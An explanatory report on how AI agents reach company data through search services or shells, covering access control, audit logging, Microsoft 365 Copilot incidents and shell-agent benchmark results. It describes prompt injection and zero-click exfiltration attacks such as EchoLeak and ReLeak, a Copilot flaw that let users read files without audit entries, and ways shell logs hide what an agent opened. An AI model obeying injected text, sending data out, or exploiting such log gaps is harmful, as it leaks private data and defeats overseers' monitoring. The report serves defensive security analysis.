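# Access control, logging and monitoring when AI agents read data through a shell

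## How agents reach data: a search service or a shell

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and acting on their results. Many organisations now let agents work with internal documents such as contracts, patient records, source code and support tickets. Some of those documents are off limits to the person using the agent. The organisation therefore has to decide which documents the agent may read on that person's behalf (access control), record what it reads (logging) and check that record for problems (monitoring). How hard these tasks are depends on how the agent reaches the documents.

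The older way for an agent to reach data is through a retrieval interface, a search service that takes a query and returns a limited set of documents or passages. The newer way is to give the agent a shell, a command line where it can run general programs such as grep, cat and Python and read the files directly. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two and found that agents with a shell did better on several benchmarks, which explains much of the interest in shells. But a search service is a convenient place to check permissions, log reads and limit what the agent receives. When a shell replaces it, these controls are lost or have to move to other parts of the system.

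### The search route

Before anyone asks a question, software collects the documents, cuts them into passages and builds an index, either of words or of embeddings (lists of numbers that put passages with similar meanings close together). A service that enforces permissions must index those too. Microsoft documents a preview feature of Azure AI Search, its commercial search service, that does this for some sources. An indexing program copies each file's access control list, which names the users and groups who may read it, into the index beside the text.

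The application then sends the user's query to the service with a token that identifies the user. The service looks up the user's groups and adds a filter based on them to the query, so that only documents with a matching entry can appear. It returns the top k results, where k is a number the developer chooses. The harness, which is the program around the model that runs its tool calls and manages its context, puts the passages into the context, and the model answers from them. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The service can log the user, the query, the time and the identifiers of the documents it returned. Recording this takes little effort. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026), a dataset of search agents' behaviour, collected the identifiers by intercepting calls to the retriever.

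Sources disagree about when to check permissions. OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization*, a guide to an open-source permission system, recommends retrieving candidate documents, checking each against the user's permissions and passing on those that are allowed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates filtering after retrieval as the weakest of three designs, because the store has already served the forbidden passage and a single faulty filter would let it reach the model. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler leak. If the service ranks documents by their content before it checks permissions, the order of the results can itself reveal information. In the paper's design, the search returns only document identifiers, a fixed rule decides which are allowed, and the service then fetches the text. This seems the best answer to the objection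 to filtering after retrieval, since the rule applies before any forbidden text leaves the store.

A search service is a chokepoint, a single component through which every read of the data must pass, so it can check, limit and log each one. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) described this idea as "protected subsystems", in which only certain programs can touch the data and everyone else must come in through fixed entry points. The paper also set out the principle of complete mediation, under which the system checks every access to every protected object.

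In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026), an agent inspected a large collection of Slovak web text with a fixed budget of document reads and no shell. It also had a separate counting tool, which could return document text without using any of the budget. The researchers checked every logged call and found that the agent had not used the tool that way in their three main runs. The budget held because of how the agent happened to behave, since nothing in the tool prevented it from reading more.

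A chokepoint also enforces labels whether or not they are correct. Thornton and colleagues tested their gate on all 2,520 pairings of 24 requesters with 105 documents, and its decisions matched the policy every time, as expected of a fixed rule. But when language models wrote the labels, they got the access list right on as few as 23% of documents, and the gate would have enforced the wrong lists too. Microsoft also warns that permission changes at the source reach the search service only after a delay.

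### The shell route

Anthropic's *Bash tool*, the developer documentation for giving Claude models a command line, describes the shell route. The model replies with a request that names a command, such as a grep for a customer's name across a directory. The harness passes the command to a shell process that it keeps open between calls, and the shell starts grep. As grep tries to open each file, the operating system checks the identity of the process against the file's permissions, then opens the file or denies access. Grep's output, including any error messages, goes back to the model as text, and the model either requests another command or answers.

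According to the Linux manual's *credentials(7)* page, each process carries numeric user and group IDs, which the kernel uses to decide on file access, and a child process inherits copies of its parent's IDs. Every program the agent starts therefore ordinarily has the rights of the account under which the harness started the shell.

With a shell, the operating system still checks access to each file as a program opens it, and in that narrow sense its checks may be more complete than a search service's. But a shell lacks the search service's component that receives the user's identity with each query, returns a few passages and logs which ones. Elastic's *The shell tool is not a silver bullet for context engineering* concludes that a shell needs an isolated environment and a log of all commands. Elastic sells search software, so it has an interest in the comparison, but Anthropic gives the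 same advice.

### Readable, opened and shown data

When an agent uses a search service, the difference between what the agent read and what the model saw rarely matters. It matters in a shell, where the two can differ. Readable data is what the agent's process has permission to read. Opened data is what its commands actually read. Shown data is the text that enters the model's context.

A shell command can read more data than the model sees. According to the Linux manual's *grep(1)* page, a recursive grep reads all files under a directory but prints only the matching lines or, with another option, only a count for each file. The harness may then shorten the output. Li and colleagues capped each tool result at 50,000 or 20,000 characters in most of their settings, which limits what the model sees but not what grep reads.

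Suppose a company keeps 10,000 documents in one directory tree, and the user may read 2,000 of them. If the agent runs twenty queries through the search service and each returns ten passages, the model sees at most 200 passages, all from the permitted documents. The agent would need at least 200 queries to see one passage from each of the 2,000. The ten-passage cap slows reading without limiting the total, though each query leaves a log entry. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists several attacks that use repeated queries to recover as much of a collection as possible.

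With a shell, the agent runs one recursive grep for a customer's name. If the process runs under the user's own account, grep opens 2,000 files and the operating system blocks access to the other 8,000. Suppose the name occurs on 30 lines in 12 of the permitted files. The model receives those lines, along with error messages about the unreadable files unless the command suppresses them.

Now suppose the same command runs under a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person, and the company has given this account access to the whole collection so that one agent can serve every employee. Grep opens all 10,000 files. If the name also occurs on 120 lines in 48 files that the user may not read, the model receives 150 lines, four-fifths of them from those files. The operating system has worked correctly, because it applied the permissions of the account that ran the command.

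| Invented example | Readable | Opened | Shown | Usual log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty queries to the search service | 2,000 documents, only through the service | At most 200 passages | At most 200 passages | Twenty queries, with user and document identifiers |
| One recursive grep, user's account | 2,000 files | 2,000 files | 30 lines from 12 files | One command and some or all of its output |
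| One recursive grep, service account | 10,000 files | 10,000 files | 150 lines from 60 files | The same, under the service account's name |

A reviewer with the search log can compare its identifiers with the user's permissions and quickly tell whether the search returned anything forbidden. The shell log records much less. Anthropic advises developers to log every command and its output, but the sample code on the same page keeps only the first 200 characters of output. At 100 characters a line, that preserves two of the 30 lines. Even the full output would identify only the 12 files with a match, because grep prints nothing for the 1,988 files it opened without finding one. A list of opened files has to come from the operating system. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that many systems kept a date of last use for each file, but that would not help much here, since one grep opens all 2,000 files.

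In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish between an action that a log covers and one that a reviewer can reconstruct from it. A log that records a database call but omits the query and the returned data covers the call, but a reviewer can't use it to reconstruct what happened. They also prove that a single field missing from the record format can make a whole class of policies impossible to check, however many events the log holds. In the service-account case, that field is the user for whom the agent acted. Without it, no reviewer can determine whether the 120 extra lines broke a rule.

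NIST, the US standards institute, says that shared credentials undermine accountability because they obscure who is making a request. Biometric Update, a trade publication, reported that one NIST project will examine logs that trace an action to the agent's own identity and then to the person who delegated the permission. The search route has the same weakness when developers get the identity wrong. Early preview versions of Azure AI Search's permission filter returned all documents to an application that presented a service key and no user token, until Microsoft changed this in November 2025. In Thornton and colleagues' design, the assistant holds no credentials of its own and inherits exactly the permissions of the person asking.

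### What can leave

Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that permission to read a document does not include permission to send it on. An agent whose only tool is a search service has few ways to pass data on besides its answer and its queries. Programs in a shell may be able to open network connections and send data that never enters the model's context, so a transcript of everything the model saw could look harmless. Network traffic that leaves the agent's environment is called egress, and the transfer of data to a party not entitled to it is called exfiltration.

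An honest mistake can cause exfiltration, and so can prompt injection, in which the model follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction. A search service and a shell both carry this risk, because both put document text into the model's context. Zhou and Zhang describe a retrieved document that contains an instruction to copy in an extra recipient. The agent may use facts from the document for its task, but the document has no authority to add recipients. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 42 describe attacks that start by planting material in the collection, while only four of 56 defence papers concentrate on protecting the collection.

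Designers therefore also try to limit what a misled agent could do. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the permissions its task needs. For the customer search, that might mean access to one directory and no network access. The principle is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary programs because an agent chooses its own plan. Zhou and Zhang compare a plan that processes approved records locally with one that pulls a broader dataset and sends it to an outside service. The agent may need every permission it requests to carry out the second plan, even though the task doesn't require that plan.

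A sandbox enforces such limits from outside the model by restricting which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. It often uses an allowlist, a list of permitted items, and refuses everything else. Anthropic considers this kind of isolation the real control, and considers a check on the wording of commands useful only for catching obvious mistakes. But if the sandbox contains all 10,000 documents, an agent can still search all of them with grep, so choosing which files to put inside is still an access decision.

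### Four questions

After an incident, according to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a security team has to reconstruct which documents the agent read, which messages it sent and under whose authority. Much of that depends on choices that developers made before the agent ran. Four questions bring those choices out, whether the agent has a search service, a shell or some mixture:

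- Who may read what? This means the account under which the reading happens, the documents open to that account, and whether the user could have opened them too.
- What does the system record? A log may hold queries, commands, opened files or the text shown to the model, and few logs hold all of these.
- What can leave? The answer covers the agent's reply, its other tools and any egress from the environment.
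- Can a reviewer follow it? This is monitorability: how well a person or an automated reviewer can tell from the records what an agent did and why. A search log can fail here too. According to *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026), production logs lack a field that connects a retrieval with the action that later used its result, so a reviewer has to infer the connection from timing.

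## Microsoft 365 Copilot: company data behind a search service

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs that uses a company's own mail, chats and files to answer questions. It had about 15 million paid seats in early 2026, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Copilot reaches most of the company's data through a search service that Microsoft runs, which makes that service a chokepoint. Since 2024, researchers and customers have found failures in the service's log, its label rules and its control over what data leaves.

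### From question to answer

Microsoft keeps a two-part index of each company's data. One part spans the organisation and covers text files on SharePoint Online, where companies keep shared documents. The other covers each user's mailbox and working documents. When a user types a question, Copilot searches the index and Microsoft Graph, the interface to a company's data in Microsoft 365. A language model writes an answer from the results, and Copilot consults Graph and the index again before the answer appears in Word or Teams.

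The shared index holds text from files that many employees are not allowed to read, but a search returns only content the user already has permission to open. Microsoft says that every prompt runs in the security context of the user who wrote it. In the earlier example of 10,000 documents, Copilot could draw only on the 2,000 the user is allowed to read. Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain* reports that Microsoft restated this rule when it revised its privacy guidance.

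Copilot can read open files without going through the search service. If a user has a document open in Word, Microsoft allows Copilot to work with its content even when the file is on a USB stick or a network drive. The Office program, rather than the search service, then has to apply the restrictions.

### Labels and data-loss rules

A company may want to let an employee read a contract but not copy text from it. Microsoft 365 handles this with sensitivity labels, which are tags such as "Confidential" on a file or email. A label can also encrypt the item and attach usage rights to it. Copilot summarises an encrypted item only if the user has both the VIEW right and the EXTRACT right, which permits copying text. A user with only VIEW gets a link to the item but no summary. The person who applied the encryption always has both rights. Copilot can't read items under Double Key Encryption, which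 Microsoft intends for a company's most sensitive data.

A label without encryption keeps content out of Copilot's answers only if administrators also write a rule for that label in Microsoft's data loss prevention system (DLP). Copilot then leaves the content of items with that label out of its answers. The item can still appear among the citations, so the user may learn that it exists and can open it directly. Microsoft says the rule doesn't cover emails sent before 1 January 2025, calendar invitations, or files stored outside SharePoint Online and OneDrive. A change to a rule can take four hours to reach Copilot.

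A newer kind of DLP rule checks the prompt. If a user types a credit card number, for example, the rule can block the answer or stop Copilot from searching the web with that prompt. Microsoft (2025) scheduled the general release for late March 2026. These rules check only typed text, and DLP doesn't scan files the user uploads with the prompt.

When a user drafts a Word document with Copilot from labelled files, the draft inherits the label with the highest priority, though the user can normally change it afterwards. But a label on a whole team or site doesn't pass to the items inside it, so a company that relies on labels has to put them on individual items. Microsoft gives the example of a team labelled Confidential, whose channel messages Copilot can summarise without showing any label. Copilot Chat also ignores labels on data from outside sources that it gets through plugins and connectors.

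### What an audit record holds

Microsoft logs each exchange with Copilot automatically where a company has auditing turned on. The main fields, which Microsoft and its published record schema describe, are these:

| Field | What it records |
|---|---|
| UserID, CreationDate | Who used Copilot, and when |
| AppHost, AgentId | The program that hosted the exchange, and any agent involved |
| AccessedResources | Each file, email or other item: its identifier, name, location, type and label, and whether the action succeeded |
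| PolicyDetails (for each item) | The policy that blocked or restricted access, if one did |
| XPIADetected (for each item) | Whether Microsoft detected a prompt injection in the item |
| Messages | Identifiers of the prompt and the responses |
| AISystemPlugin | Plugins in use, including web search |

The record contains the identifiers found in any good search log, and it also shows each item's label and where a policy took effect. But it lists whole items, not the passages that reached the model, so a reviewer who sees a 200-page report in the list can't tell which page Copilot used.

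Microsoft's pages are inconsistent about whether the audit log contains the conversation. One page on Copilot security says that the log captures prompts and responses, while another says that auditing records the activity but not the text. The published fields support the second account, since they hold only message identifiers. The text is in the user's mailbox, where investigators can find it with eDiscovery, Microsoft's tool for legal searches. A reviewer who wants to know why Copilot opened a file must therefore match the audit record to the mailbox text, which the company's retention policy may already have deleted. The audit record also doesn't identify the user's device or show when Copilot in Teams refers to a meeting transcript.

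### Oversharing

The permission filter enforces whatever permissions the company has set, including careless ones. Suppose a manager saves a salary spreadsheet on a SharePoint site that all employees may open. Few would find it by browsing. An employee then asks Copilot what people in her job earn. The index matches her question to the spreadsheet by meaning, the permission check succeeds, and the figures appear in the answer. Every component has worked as Microsoft designed it, but the employee has seen data the company never meant to show her. Administrators call this oversharing. It existed before Copilot, but a good search service makes it much easier to run into.

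When someone creates a sharing link that works for everyone in the company, Microsoft adds the file only to the personal indexes of people who have opened the link, not to the organisation-wide index. This limits the problem, but it doesn't protect the salary spreadsheet, because the whole site is open to all employees.

Microsoft also sells or includes several tools for the clean-up. A weekly data risk assessment looks for content that a company may have shared too widely. An administrator can then restrict a site to one group, which shuts out everyone else, even people who previously had permission or a link, or exclude the site from search, which hides it from both Copilot's index and ordinary search. Restricting the site corrects the permission, but excluding it leaves the permission unchanged and only makes the file harder to find. If the employee later ran an agent with a shell on a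 synchronised copy of an excluded site, grep would still open the spreadsheet. A company that has relied on search exclusions should therefore repair its permissions before it gives anyone's agent a shell.

### Confidential mail in Sent Items

On 21 January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising emails with a confidential label, although their DLP rules excluded them. In advisory CW1226324, issued on 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders appear to have been unaffected, though TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that conversations in the two affected folders presumably include incoming messages too.

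Microsoft was rolling out a fix to customers by 10 February. Office 365 IT Pros tested it with a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot mentioned that the email existed but withheld its content, as the rule requires. According to the Office 365 IT Pros article, Sent Items is an obvious place to test a rule about confidential mail, since senders' copies are kept there.

*Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (Intelligibberish, 2026) reports Microsoft's response that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. The permission filter does seem to have held throughout, but that doesn't answer the complaint. A company writes such a rule to keep certain text out of the model's context and generated answers, even when the user is allowed to read the original. Once the text is in a summary, the user can easily paste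 it somewhere else, and while it is in the context, any prompt injection that arrives with other material can reach it.

The scale of the failure is unknown. TechInformed found that public copies of Microsoft's incident notices did not include the date the defect was introduced or the number of customers or emails involved.

### Reads that the audit log missed

The log had failed earlier, and customers had little chance of noticing. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, was testing a monitoring feature that depended on Copilot's audit records. He noticed that Copilot sometimes summarized a file but the audit entry didn't name it. He then found that a user could cause this deliberately for any file. His account for Pistachio, *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, gives the example of an employee who reads company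 files before leaving to join a competitor. The ordinary file log would not have helped, because a read through Copilot is logged only as a Copilot interaction, not as a normal file access.

Korman reported the flaw at once. Microsoft changed Copilot's behaviour within a week and told him on 2 August that a full fix would arrive on 17 August. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Tony Redmond, 2025) confirmed on 22 August that the records now listed the SharePoint files used for each answer. Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had already described the flaw at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, so it had probably existed for at least a year.

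Microsoft told Korman on 14 August that it had no plans to inform customers. It also declined to issue a CVE, the public identifier that security teams use to track a vulnerability. It first said that CVEs are for fixes that require customers to act, and this fix would reach Copilot automatically. The heise online article *AI assistant* notes that Microsoft had promised a year before to issue CVEs for critical cloud flaws even when customers had nothing to install. When Korman raised the same point, Microsoft replied that it had rated this flaw "important", which is below "critical". Korman accepts that this followed the policy, but he thinks the policy is wrong.

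Korman's company has a commercial interest in security monitoring, but Microsoft's own rating and fix leave little doubt that the flaw was real. Korman also has the better argument about notice. Customers had old records to reconsider even though they had no software to update, especially if they had used the log to clear an employee of suspicion or to satisfy a rule on medical data. Some could perhaps have filled the gaps from conversations stored in users' mailboxes, but only if they knew about the gaps and looked before their retention policies deleted the text.

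### EchoLeak and the problem of where data goes

In the failures described so far, the text stayed with a user who had permission to read it. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which the start-up Aim Security disclosed on 11 June 2025, allowed an outsider to make Copilot send out a company's private data without any click by the user. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a page in a vulnerability tracker, lists two severity scores out of ten, 9.3 (critical) and 7.5 (high). Even the lower score is for an attack that requires no account and no help from the user.

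Aim found the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft tried a fix in April, discovered related problems in May and completed the repair before the disclosure in June. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss said in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) that five months was very long for such a repair. He thought it took so long partly because the problem was new to the teams involved. Microsoft said that the flaw had affected no customers and that customers did not need to do anything.

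The permission filter could not have prevented EchoLeak. It checks whether the user may read a document, and the user was entitled to read every document involved. It doesn't check who will receive the result. Zhou and Zhang draw this distinction between permission to read a document and permission to send it on. A DLP rule could have reduced the damage by keeping labelled items out of the context, but the confidential-mail bug shows that such rules sometimes failed.

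Gruss blamed the design of current agents, which process trusted instructions and untrusted text together. He expected a lasting solution to need either models that separate the two better or compulsory limits in the software around them. Events since then support him, as Microsoft has repaired each reported route and researchers have kept finding others. In June 2026, *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) reported a flaw that could have let an attacker steal Copilot data after a single click. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three more ways for an outsider to extract data, with no click at all. Simonovich works for Cato Networks, which sells protection against such attacks, but Microsoft did patch all three, on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. Cato knew of no real attacks. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI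 Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), a documented sandbox block on outbound traffic had failed.

Data can also reach the wrong people without an attacker. Channel Agent, a related assistant in Teams, answers questions inside a group channel. It checks whether the person asking may use a document, but Microsoft says it doesn't check the other channel members, who will see the same answer. The person asking gets a warning, and administrators can turn the agent off, but DLP rules on labelled files don't apply to it. Copilot is also permitted to send some data out through web searches. According to an older Microsoft privacy page, it may send Bing a few words from the prompt or from company data, without the identity of the user or the company. Administrators can block this too.

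### What customers get from a single gate

Microsoft maintains the search service's permission check for Copilot's customers, and none of these incidents shows the service returning a document that the user could not already open. Microsoft also fixed the audit log, EchoLeak and the label rule on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. A company with agents running in shells on 5,000 laptops would have to find out which laptops had the faulty version and update each one. But Copilot's customers can't inspect the search service, so they depend on Microsoft to tell them when it fails, and Microsoft chose not to tell them about the audit log failure.

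A separate control has to limit where an answer can go. It can check who will receive the text, or keep private data apart from outside connections, as Microsoft does in its research agent with a terminal.

A complete log also requires more than routing every read through one service. Microsoft's software still has to write an entry for each read, and for some requests it left the file out of the entry. A sounder design would release a document only after logging its identifier. Customers can't make Copilot work that way, but they can test its log. An administrator can ask Copilot to summarise fifty known files in various ways and check that all fifty appear in the audit records. Korman found the omission by running a similar test for another purpose.

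## Direct corpus interaction: what agents gain when the search service is removed

Copilot works mostly from what Microsoft's search service returns. In May 2026 Li and colleagues tested what an agent gains by searching the files itself through a shell, a method they call direct corpus interaction. Later experiments show which parts of the accuracy gain depend on an open shell.

### The main comparison

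The main test used BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of 830 hard research questions with a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents averaging about 5,200 words each. Each question identifies its subject only through several clues. One question describes a football match that ended 1–0 before fewer than 35,000 people, and asks for the club of a player on the losing side. The shell agent listed a directory of sports pages, noticed a file named after England's 1–0 win over Belgium in 1990, and opened it to check the clues. It then read a newspaper article in which the England players recalled the match, looked up two Belgian players' birth dates, and answered AJ Auxerre.

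Both agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The search agent sent queries to an embedding retriever, and the shell agent ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with terminal tools. The shell agent answered 80.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 69.0% for the search agent. The whole test cost $1,016 with the shell agent and $1,440 with the search agent, or about $1.22 and $1.73 a question. The shell agent correctly answered 176 questions that the search agent missed, and missed 76 that the search agent answered correctly, a gap of 100. If the two were equally good, the gap would rarely exceed about 31, so the shell agent's lead on this benchmark is unlikely to be due to chance.

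However, the shell may not account for the whole lead. The search agent ran in the benchmark's official pipeline and the shell agent ran in Claude Code, so the harness differed as well as the search method. The paper also reports a 30.7-point lead on six sets of factual questions, but this is weak evidence about search methods because the shell agent used Sonnet 4.6 and the search agents used much smaller open models.

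### Fewer relevant documents, more right answers

Li and colleagues compared how many of the relevant documents the shell and search agents found on 100 of the questions, using two cheaper agents that both ran on GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model. They measured coverage, the share of a question's relevant documents that appear anywhere in the agent's record, either as search results or in the output of a command. The shell agent averaged only 28.0% coverage, against 56.7% for the search agent, yet it answered 73% of the questions correctly, against 45% for the search agent.

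They then measured localization, which is how narrowly the agent homes in on a passage once it has found a relevant document. The calculation divides text into segments of a fixed length:

localization = 1 − log(segments shown) / log(segments in the document)

An extract of one segment from a 100-segment document scores 1, an extract of ten scores 0.5 and the whole document scores 0. The researchers averaged the scores of the best extract from each relevant document that appeared. On a scale of 0 to 100, the shell agent scored 48.4 and the search agent 21.7.

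Their explanation is that most of these questions have only one to four relevant documents, and finding one is often enough to make progress, because the agent can search inside it, pick up a name and grep for it elsewhere. The two small agents found at least one relevant document about equally often, on 70 and 74 of the 100 questions. The larger agents' results also fit this explanation. Of the 176 questions that only the shell agent got right, the search agent had retrieved every relevant document for 59, some for 83 and none for 34.

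The localization scores are weaker support because grep prints single lines and the scoring counts each matching line as an extract. A shell agent would therefore score well even if short extracts did not improve its answers.

The small shell agent answered 73 questions correctly, but a relevant document appeared in its record for only 70, so at least three correct answers have no labelled source. The model may have remembered these answers or found them in unlabelled documents, or the scoring program may have failed to match some output to its file. Someone auditing the agent's work would have to choose between the same explanations.

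Coverage counts only the data shown to the model. The shell agent's model saw fewer of the relevant documents than the model that used a search service, but its commands could open the entire collection many times over. An organisation that judged access by the transcript would wrongly conclude that the shell agent had less of it.

### Does the agent need an open shell?

A shell that runs any program is much harder to secure than a tool that only searches or reads files, so Li and colleagues also tested the small agent with two tools, one to read files and one to search them with grep. The table includes a second search agent that used BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight.

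| Small agent, 100 questions | Correct | Tool calls per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 search | 32% | 19 | $0.053 |
| Embedding search | 45% | 18 | $0.050 |
| Read and grep only | 61% | 19 | $0.036 |
| Open bash | 73% | 35 | $0.102 |

Open bash scored 28 points higher than embedding search. The restricted tools scored 16 points higher than embedding search and cost the least of the four setups. Gaining the other 12 points required open bash, which cost nearly three times as much as the restricted tools.

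With 100 questions, those last 12 points are uncertain. If we treat the two results as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.61 × 0.39 / 100 + 0.73 × 0.27 / 100) ≈ 0.066

or 6.6 points. The 95% interval is 12 ± 13, which runs from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 25. The interval is narrower if both agents answered the same questions, because some of the luck in the draw then cancels out. How much narrower depends on how many questions changed from right to wrong or back. In the main comparison about 30% did. At that rate, open bash would have won 21 questions and lost 9, and the interval would be roughly 2 to 22 points.

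Open bash probably helped this agent, but the test was too small to show whether the benefit was trivial or very large. Harness settings matter on a similar scale, since the open-bash agent's score ranged from 69% to 77% depending on how the harness trimmed old output. A run on all 830 questions would cut the margin of error to about 4.5 points. An organisation considering an open shell to improve accuracy should want a test of about that size on its own documents.

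The 16-point gain from read and grep is somewhat more certain, with an interval of about 2 to 30 points. These tools are also easier to secure. Each takes a path and perhaps a pattern, so the harness can check the path before opening any file and record which files matched. Mintlify's virtual file system answers shell-like commands from a permission-checked database, while Progent and AC4A apply policies that limit tool calls to what the task requires. Without such a check, removing Python and network programs limits what the agent can do with the data, but it can still read the same data.

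### The harness and the opponent

Other experiments suggest that the harness, the program around the model, matters as much as the choice between search and shell. In *BM25 Wins at Scale*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B, a Chinese open model, in three harnesses with the same 1,144 company documents and 150 questions. It scored 43.9 in OpenAI's Codex, 82.3 in the minimal coding harness Pi, and 86.3 in the researchers' own harness. OpenAI presumably didn't design Codex for Qwen, which may explain part of the low score.

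The harness that scored 86.3 had no shell. It offered three read-only tools: one listed up to 200 names in a directory, one returned up to 30 paths of files containing a fixed string, and one read the first 8,000 characters of a document. The tools rejected any path outside the collection. The harness's 4-point lead over Pi is within sampling error, but there is no sign that the narrow tools lowered its score.

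*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared grep with embedding search on 116 questions about long chat histories. Grep scored higher in all ten combinations of model and harness when the results went straight into the model's context. When the harness instead wrote the results to a file for the agent to open, with the same documents and questions, embedding search scored higher in five of the ten, and GPT-5.4's score with grep in Codex fell from 93.1% to 55.2%.

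The paper also reports that Claude Opus 4.6 with grep scored 93.1% in a custom harness and 76.7% in Claude Code. That gap is doubtful because a second experiment in the same paper gives 94.0% for what appears to be the same Claude Code set-up, which is higher than the custom harness scored there. Sen and colleagues' grep was a purpose-built search script, so their results support matching exact words over using embeddings but don't show that agents need an open shell.

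The shell's measured advantage also depends on the strength of the search agent it is compared with. *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* (Zhuang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) repeated the small-model comparison with a BM25 agent that could also open whole documents. This agent scored 65%, against 71% for the pure shell. Li and colleagues' BM25 agent scored 32% with the same model. The two papers may have drawn different samples of 100 questions, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain a 33-point difference. Much of the small agent's 28-point gain may therefore reflect a weak baseline. With a third model, Xiaomi's mimo-v2.5-pro, the ordinary search agent beat the shell by 73% to 60%, mostly because the shell agent ran out of time on 18 questions.

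### What a log of the shell agent would contain

In the main experiment, 62.4% of the larger agent's tool calls went to Bash and 33.0% to Claude Code's built-in Grep tool. A log that kept only tool names would show only "Bash" for most of what the agent did. Li and colleagues had to read the commands to find out what the Bash calls were for. They sorted the calls into ten purposes, including chained searches (22.3% of Bash calls), looking at the text around a match (18.0%) and finding files (14.0%), while only 9.1% read a full document.

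The small agent's 3,168 commands were more uniform. It used 56.2% of them to run ripgrep, a fast relative of grep, and keep only the first few lines of output. Another 20.6% chained one search into another. It printed a whole file with cat in 0.1% of commands, or about three times in 100 questions. An alarm for reading whole documents would rarely have gone off, although the agent was searching the full collection throughout. About 76 commands ran short Python programs, and a reviewer would have to read each program to know what it did.

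In *GrepSeek*, Salemi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to search with shell commands. They argue that its behaviour is directly interpretable because the commands can be read. This is an advantage over an embedding retriever, which ranks documents without giving a reason for preferring one to another. A command that searches for "London" and then for "1990" shows what the agent was looking for, but not which files the search opened. When the agent keeps only the first ten matches, ripgrep may stop before it has read every file, and because it reads several files at once, the exact command doesn't determine which ones it reached.

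Training also led the GrepSeek agent to use fewer commands and take more text from each. During reinforcement learning, in which the model practises and gets a reward for correct answers, it went from 3.06 commands per question to 2.56. Salemi and colleagues describe a shift from separate searches to longer chains of programs. Because each log entry then covers more work, the number of commands becomes a poorer guide to how much data the agent has gone through.

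### What the shell could reach

Li and colleagues switched off Claude Code's web search and web fetch tools. They also blocked its access to a data directory where it could have found the answers, since the shell agent could open anything its account could, including files outside the task. The block would have been unnecessary for a search agent, which could reach data only through a retriever that indexed just the collection.

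A company faces the same problem with higher stakes, because the directory beside the contracts might hold a password file or another client's records. The researchers knew which directory to exclude because they had put the answers there, but an administrator preparing an employee's machine seldom knows its contents that well. An allowlist of directories is therefore safer than a list of exclusions. Sen and colleagues used this approach in some of their tests, running the coding agents in a sandbox that contained only the relevant files.

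File and folder names can also leak information. In a worked example from one of the ranking tests in Li and colleagues' paper, the agent has to find passages that help answer a question about why insects are attracted to light. Its first command lists a directory named "insects_attracted_to_light", which contains all five relevant passages. A retriever that compares only text doesn't use directory names, so they may account for some of the shell agent's 21.5-point lead on the ranking tests. A company folder called "Planned redundancies" would likewise reveal information even if every file inside it were unreadable.

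The ethics statement in *GrepSeek* recommends sandboxing, access control, limits on commands and auditing for anyone who adapts the system to real data. The experiments measure accuracy, time and cost, but don't test whether those safeguards work or how much they reduce accuracy.

### Larger collections

The shell's advantage shrinks as the collection grows. When Li and colleagues doubled the collection from 100,000 to 200,000 documents by adding unrelated ones, the larger agent's tool calls rose from 38.5 to 86.9 per question, its cost more than doubled and its accuracy fell by 13.6 points. At 400,000 documents, it made 122.4 calls per question, scored 37.5% and hit the limit on tool calls in 20 of the 100 questions. A score of 37.5% is impossible on 100 questions marked right or wrong, but it equals 30 correct out of 80, so the researchers may have left out the 20 unfinished questions.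 If they did, the agent answered only 30% of the full set correctly.

Wang and colleagues studied this decline in more detail, using 500 questions about a fictional company. They increased the company's files in steps from 1,144 to 511,959, keeping the relevant documents and the most misleading ones at every size. At the smallest size, the file-reading agent scored 77.4 and a simple BM25 system scored 74.7, but the agent used 39 times as much text per question. BM25 overtook the agent at around 10 million tokens (the word fragments that models read), or somewhat under 10,000 documents. With all the files included, BM25 scored 50.5 and the agent 30.7.

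That crossover point does not apply generally. Li and colleagues' shell agent still did better on a collection of about 500 million words, far larger than the crossover size. But they compared it with an embedding retriever. In Wang and colleagues' tests, an embedding retriever also scored below the file agent at every size reported for both, though only by 29.9 to 30.7 at the largest of these sizes. Wang and colleagues' company questions contain exact names and terms, which suit BM25. When they paraphrased the questions on the smallest collection, the file agent led by 73.3 to 63.9.

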